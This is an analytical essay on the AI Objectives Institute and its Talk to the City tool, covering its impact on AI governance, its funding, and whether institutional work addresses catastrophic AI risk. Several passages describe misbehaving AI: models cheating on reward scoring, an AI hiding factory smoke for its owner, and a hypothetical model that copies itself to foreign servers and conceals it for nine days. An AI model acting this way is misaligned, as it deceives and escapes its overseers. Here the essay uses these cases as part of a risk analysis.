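Recursive Public was the most direct attempt to influence an AI company. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with AOI and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic group. OpenAI paid for it as one of ten projects in a program on democratic input to AI. About 1,000 people took part, and the international group wrote and voted on 389 statements about priorities for governing AI. The team kept the 250 statements that had more than five votes and at least 75% of voters on one side. Talk to the City grouped these statements by meaning, and an analyst then described each group by hand.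 Participants largely agreed about digital rights and the power of AI companies, and were more divided over geopolitics and security.

There was much less agreement on a narrower question. A youth group was asked whether AI's answers on matters such as women's rights should depend on local laws and culture. It reached 70% agreement on only 2 of 51 statements, compared with 307 of 389 in the international group. Decisions about AI are usually closer to this kind of narrow question, so a map of shared priorities may not help much in making them.

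The participants were also unusual. In the international group, 52% worked in or around AI and 52% came from the UK. Devine and colleagues defend such samples as a way to hear from groups with a particular stake, but OpenAI could not infer global opinion from them. The team sent OpenAI the results with no arrangement for a decision to follow. In vTaiwan's usual process, Taiwan's parliament makes the decision, and Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of an equivalent step was a significant departure.

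OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) discusses Recursive Public among its lessons, so people at the company did read the results. It also announces a new team to build public input into OpenAI's models, but does not credit the project with any specific decision. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company later surveyed more than 1,000 people and revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, where their views differed from it. That revision would be step 4 for OpenAI's own survey. There seems to be no evidence that Talk to the City played a part, though Recursive Public, one of ten projects, may have helped persuade the company that such surveys were worth doing.

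There is less evidence that the tool changed anything in the remaining cases. Turan told the Taiwanese ministry that the Michigan report had gone to "Congress people", and counted this as a win because everyone could now point to the same document. It is unclear whether any member of Congress read it. In Japan, nishio lists a May 2024 experiment with public comments on AI and copyright collected by the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs, but there is no sign that the agency used the analysis. The notes also mention the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, and a Nippon TV election program that used the tool and put live questions to serving politicians. The politicians may have seen the results, but nothing in the notes suggests that a policy changed as a result. At the Mina Foundation, AOI tested the tool on suggestions from board members and kept the report confidential.

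Most of these uses date from 2023 and 2024. There seems to be no public record of anyone using Talk to the City on a question of AI governance in 2025 or 2026, or of the union study that AOI planned in 2024. A recent American project shows how much work it can take to get even to step 2. Nextgov's *Inside the effort to connect Congress with the feds enacting its policies* (2026) describes Departure Dialogues, which gathered advice for Congress from 50 federal employees who had lost their jobs. The organizers used AI to find patterns, though Nextgov does not name the tool. They also wrote an index for legislators and a guide to their methods, and the Niskanen Center's *What breaks after passage* advertises a briefing in a House office building. The project was not about AI policy, but AOI's case studies describe little similar effort to get a report to the people who could act on it.

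### Funders and researchers

AOI might also reduce AI risk indirectly, by influencing people who fund or study the field. The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, recommended a $500,000 grant to AOI in October 2023, partly for another project, Moral Mirror. The grant notice, *Ai Objectives Institute*, describes the work as a way to make human values more likely to thrive alongside extremely capable AI. AOI has also had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These grants show that funders concerned with AI risk found the idea promising, but they came too early to reflect what the tool has achieved.

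Academic work mentions the tool without testing it. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) lists it in its bibliography, *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes its part in Recursive Public, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) names it and Remesh as tools that have added some summarizing and sorting by topic. Researchers in the field evidently know about it, but none of these mentions suggests it changed the direction of their work.

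AOI's largest opportunity may have been a strategy workshop for AI funders that had little to do with the software. AOI helped to run it with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Effective Institutions Project, a nonprofit that advises donors. In a message on Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, the project says that participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. If they had $200 million in total and the workshop improved the use of 1% of it, $2 million would have been better spent, which is four times the Future of Life Institute's grant. But in the message, the project does not say who attended or whether anyone changed a grant afterwards.

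## Is the work peripheral to catastrophic risk?

In late 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz was one of six "recommenders" who helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on giving meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. He strongly objected to AOI's grant, and wrote that December that AOI was the only organization funded in the round that he viewed as "an active negative".

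### How AOI got the grant anyway

The fund divides money among applicants with an algorithm rather than a vote. In an account of a later round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that each recommender first estimates how much good extra money would do at each applicant. The algorithm then gives the recommenders turns, and on each turn it assigns money according to that recommender's estimates. Mowshowitz described much the same process in 2021. If one recommender thinks AOI is the best applicant and the other five think it useless or harmful, AOI still gets money on that recommender's turns, because the others cannot assign it a negative amount.

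The five could try to change the first one's mind, and in an extreme case someone could have issued an ultimatum. Each recommender also started with a weak veto, which could keep a grant off the public list but not stop the payment. They unanimously gave up these vetoes because anyone who didn't use theirs would seem to endorse the grant. Mowshowitz said he would have used his against AOI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the grant as $485,000, about 5% of the $9.6 million allocated in the round. The grant is weak evidence that the recommenders admired AOI. Mowshowitz says they had more money than good places to put it, and an applicant mostly had to convince one of them that funding it was better than doing nothing.

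### The quarrel about politics

Mowshowitz argued that people like those at AOI draw attention to the wrong problem, because it hardly matters who owns an AI if nobody can control it. He borrowed an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of AI takeover, and compared arguing over who controls AI to arguing over which monkey gets a poisoned banana first.

He also accused AOI of having a political agenda and wanting democratic control of AI in order to impose that agenda on everyone else. He thought nobody should do this, whatever their politics, and he also thought AOI's politics were wrong. He considered its goals even worse than the distraction.

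These charges rest on different assumptions. Arguing over control is a distraction if AI will be beyond anyone's control, but a political agenda is dangerous only if someone can make AI carry it out. Mowshowitz allowed for both possibilities, so he did not contradict himself. But either charge could be true of AOI without the other.

Eckersley answered only the charge about politics. He wrote that AOI was trying "quite hard" to avoid such an agenda and wanted input from people with other views. He thought AOI had probably explained itself badly, and he offered to talk. Mowshowitz was willing to talk but said they disagreed about more than politics. He added that if AOI had no agenda, its communications seemed "highly misleading". Neither seems to have published anything about a later conversation.

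Mowshowitz gave readers little information to judge by. He did not link to AOI because he did not want to send attention to something he considered harmful, and he said a full explanation would take too long. One commenter conceded that an AOI page mentioned "democratic consultation" but had not thought the phrase important. A milder view in the thread was that AOI did not seem "a great use of money" but was not obviously harmful. Wei Dai objected that markets have no objective function, which was a criticism of AOI's theory rather than its politics.

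Another commenter suggested that AOI aroused suspicion because readers who hear that capitalism could be improved may think the speaker privately wants something more radical. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* had made a similar criticism without causing alarm, perhaps because it used the vocabulary of academic economics.

Eckersley's denial was fair but incomplete. He said AOI would try not to take strong positions on political goals, but might take them on how a society chooses its economic goals. How a society makes that choice is also a political question. Someone who thinks buyers and sellers should settle most economic questions will object to a public consultation before seeing its results. AOI was therefore politically committed to giving the public more say, but that is far from forcing an agenda on people, and nothing in Talk to the City's design favors a party.

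### Later verdicts

The fund has since recommended three more grants to AOI: $492,000 in 2023, $538,000 in 2024 and $312,000 in 2026. Including the first grant, the total is about $1.8 million, all from Tallinn. The 2024 grant is better evidence of support than the 2021 grant because there was more competition. Mowshowitz, who was a recommender again in 2024, reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) that there were more than twice as many applications as in 2021 and that their quality was consistently higher. The fund's list doesn't show who favored AOI or why.

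Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026 and supported many of the same applicants, but not AOI. That proves little, because he also gave nothing in that round to METR, a leading evaluator of dangerous AI capabilities. The Future of Life Institute also showed support for AOI with a 2023 grant, announced in *Ai Objectives Institute*.

Mowshowitz does not seem to have publicly judged AOI again. Neither the 2024 guide nor its successor, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, appears to recommend it. In the 2025 post, he wrote that he silently left out groups he thought were poor choices, and others for lack of time or confidence, so AOI's omission could mean either.

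### The case that AOI's work is peripheral

Mowshowitz's point about attention can be turned into a more careful argument that has nothing to do with politics. Nobody seems to have published the whole of it against AOI. It has four premises:

1. The main danger from AI is takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control from people.
2. Better public deliberation does little to prevent takeover.
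3. There is not much time left.
4. Money and talent are scarce, so supporting AOI leaves less for work that would help more.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The concern is that developers reward models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat on the scoring. This is Goodhart's law operating inside the AI system, and reforming the developer's own goals would not be enough to remove it.

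The best reply is that people could lose control without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state funded by taxes on wages has to keep its workers reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI does most of the work and the state is funded by taxes on data centers, it loses much less by ignoring its citizens. Companies that no longer need workers can put more of their money into lobbying. People could permanently lose power this way without any AI system rebelling, and that would still be an existential catastrophe.

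Deger Turan, who led AOI after Eckersley, co-wrote the paper, so it is not wholly independent support for AOI's outlook. But Mowshowitz, AOI's harshest critic, called it good work in his 2025 guide and said he had ranked the research group behind it very highly for funding. He therefore sees value in at least some research on how people could lose power through institutions.

The paper is a stronger argument for AOI's original focus on incentives than for Talk to the City. If officials stop listening because they no longer need the public, a clearer summary of what the public wants gives them no reason to listen. People would need something to bargain with, such as a vote that still counts or a legal claim on the wealth that AI produces.

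A different reply accepts that takeover is the main threat to survival but denies that survival is all that matters. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that improving the future people get if they survive is roughly as high a priority as surviving. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future it would then get is only 10% as good as it could be. The expected result is 8% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by ten points brings this to 9%, while raising quality by ten points brings it to 16%. However, Forethought expects work on quality to be less tractable, and ten points of quality may be far harder to gain. This reply could justify AOI's work, but for a purpose other than preventing catastrophe.

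In their essay for AOI on the word "alignment", Grietzer and Jha listed AI takeover as the first of six problems. They expected the future of AI to depend on two complementary efforts, technical safety engineering and reform of the institutions that develop, deploy and govern AI. They also warned that attending only to present harms could blind people to technical dangers. For instance, research that helps AI understand social situations could also make it better at deceiving people. Tools that map what large groups believe could have the same effect.

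They then conceded that AI "must be at least minimally controllable" to inherit or strengthen a company's pursuit of profit. In the earlier factory example, the owner's AI hides smoke because the owner wants profit, so changing what is profitable changes what the AI does. If the AI has goals of its own, a tax on smoke will change the owner's behavior but may not change the AI's, so the founding argument fails in the cases that worry Christiano most.

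AOI's argument about coordination still holds after this concession, because it concerns what people do before they lose control. A company's incentives affect how much it spends on security and whether it releases a model that has failed a test. Governments can also agree to wait. Both the company's goals and the model's also matter in the wide range of intermediate cases where a model does most of what its company wants but cheats when it can.

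Some of the people most worried about AI takeover have turned to working on institutions. Mowshowitz recounts in his 2025 guide that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and now mainly campaigns for an international agreement to halt AI progress. He also recommends a group that polls the public about AI. He accepts that people hold these opinions weakly, but thinks someone has to measure them and refute false claims about what the public wants. A tool that reports public opinion in more depth could serve the same purpose. But the polling group also lobbies, and there is little sign that AOI gets its reports to legislators in the same way.

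In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) draws on the economics of delegation to give a theoretical reason for working on institutions. When a person or company (the principal) delegates a task to an AI system (the agent), the system may have the wrong objective, the principal may be unable to see what it is doing, or different principals may want different things. LaCroix concludes that engineering alone cannot solve alignment, because someone has to decide whose interests count and let those affected contest the decision. This is a good argument for institutional work in general, and Talk to the City is relevant mainly to the conflict among principals. But delegation requires some control over the agent, so the theory applies better to a badly supervised system than to one that has escaped.

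**Is there enough time?** The three years in Christiano's warning run to November 2029. AOI has existed since 2021, and there is no documented case of Talk to the City changing a decision about AI. Building habits of consultation looks too slow on that schedule. The usual reply is sound in saying that governments can act quickly in an emergency and that a delay would give technical researchers more time. But these are reasons to draft rules and talk to legislators now rather than build general tools for deliberation. AOI's case is stronger if the danger is a decade away or if loss of control is gradual.

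Money was not scarce in 2021, by Mowshowitz's own account. By 2025 he was reporting that many good applicants had outgrown what the fund could support, though he also expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to have much more to give soon. The objection that AOI takes scarce talent is weaker, because an economist it hires probably wouldn't otherwise have gone into interpretability research, though an engineer might have.

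Where a donation does the most good depends on the size of each risk as well as on how few people work on it. Suppose a donor puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, with 15 percentage points from AI takeover and 5 from controllable AI that people govern badly. If $500,000 would cut either risk by the same fraction, spending it on takeover would reduce the total risk three times as much. For AOI to be the better choice, it would have to cut the smaller risk by a fraction more than three times as large. That is possible if few others work on that risk, but a donor would want evidence, and AOI has less of it than some other institutional groups. For example, Mowshowitz reports, from private information, that the Effective Institutions Project, AOI's partner in the workshop for funders, helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab.

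### Two test cases

If a company discovered that its model had copied itself to rented servers abroad and hidden this for nine days, someone would have only hours to find the copies, shut down the servers and warn other companies. A public consultation would be useless at that point. Technical work to improve monitoring and security might have prevented the escape.

Institutions still affect how much harm results. The company may want to keep quiet to protect its share price, while the regulator knows nothing. The owner of the servers may refuse a request from a foreign government. A reporting law and an agreement between the two countries would help only if they were already in force.

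AOI could have contributed by helping such a law pass. If an earlier consultation had a 2% chance of tipping the vote, and the law had a 10% chance of preventing the loss of the model, the consultation would have had a 1 in 500 chance of preventing that loss. For a large enough disaster, that might be worth $10 of computing and some staff time, but it would be a poor substitute for security. In this case the critics are right about AOI but only partly right about institutional work.

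A government might have to decide whether to delay a new AI system for six months. The system does exactly what its operators ask, including designing dangerous viruses, and hospitals want it for drug research. Mowshowitz's metaphor of the poisoned banana doesn't apply here in the sense he meant, because people can control the system. But millions could still die from what some of them would do with it.

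Technical researchers can build filters against misuse and estimate how often they fail, but they can't settle how much risk the public should accept in return for new drugs. Patients might oppose the delay if asked a yes-or-no question, while many might say in response to an open question that they would accept it if hospitals got supervised access in the meantime. Talk to the City is built to find answers like that, and in this case its work would bear directly on a catastrophic risk, though not on AI takeover.

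The consultation might still make no difference. The government may have to keep the most alarming test results secret, so people would be judging without them. The developer could flood the consultation with AI-written comments. Officials may care more about whether a rival country will release a similar system first, which they can't learn from a summary of domestic opinion. They could also ignore the report, unless they had promised beforehand to publish a response and explain any decision that went against it.
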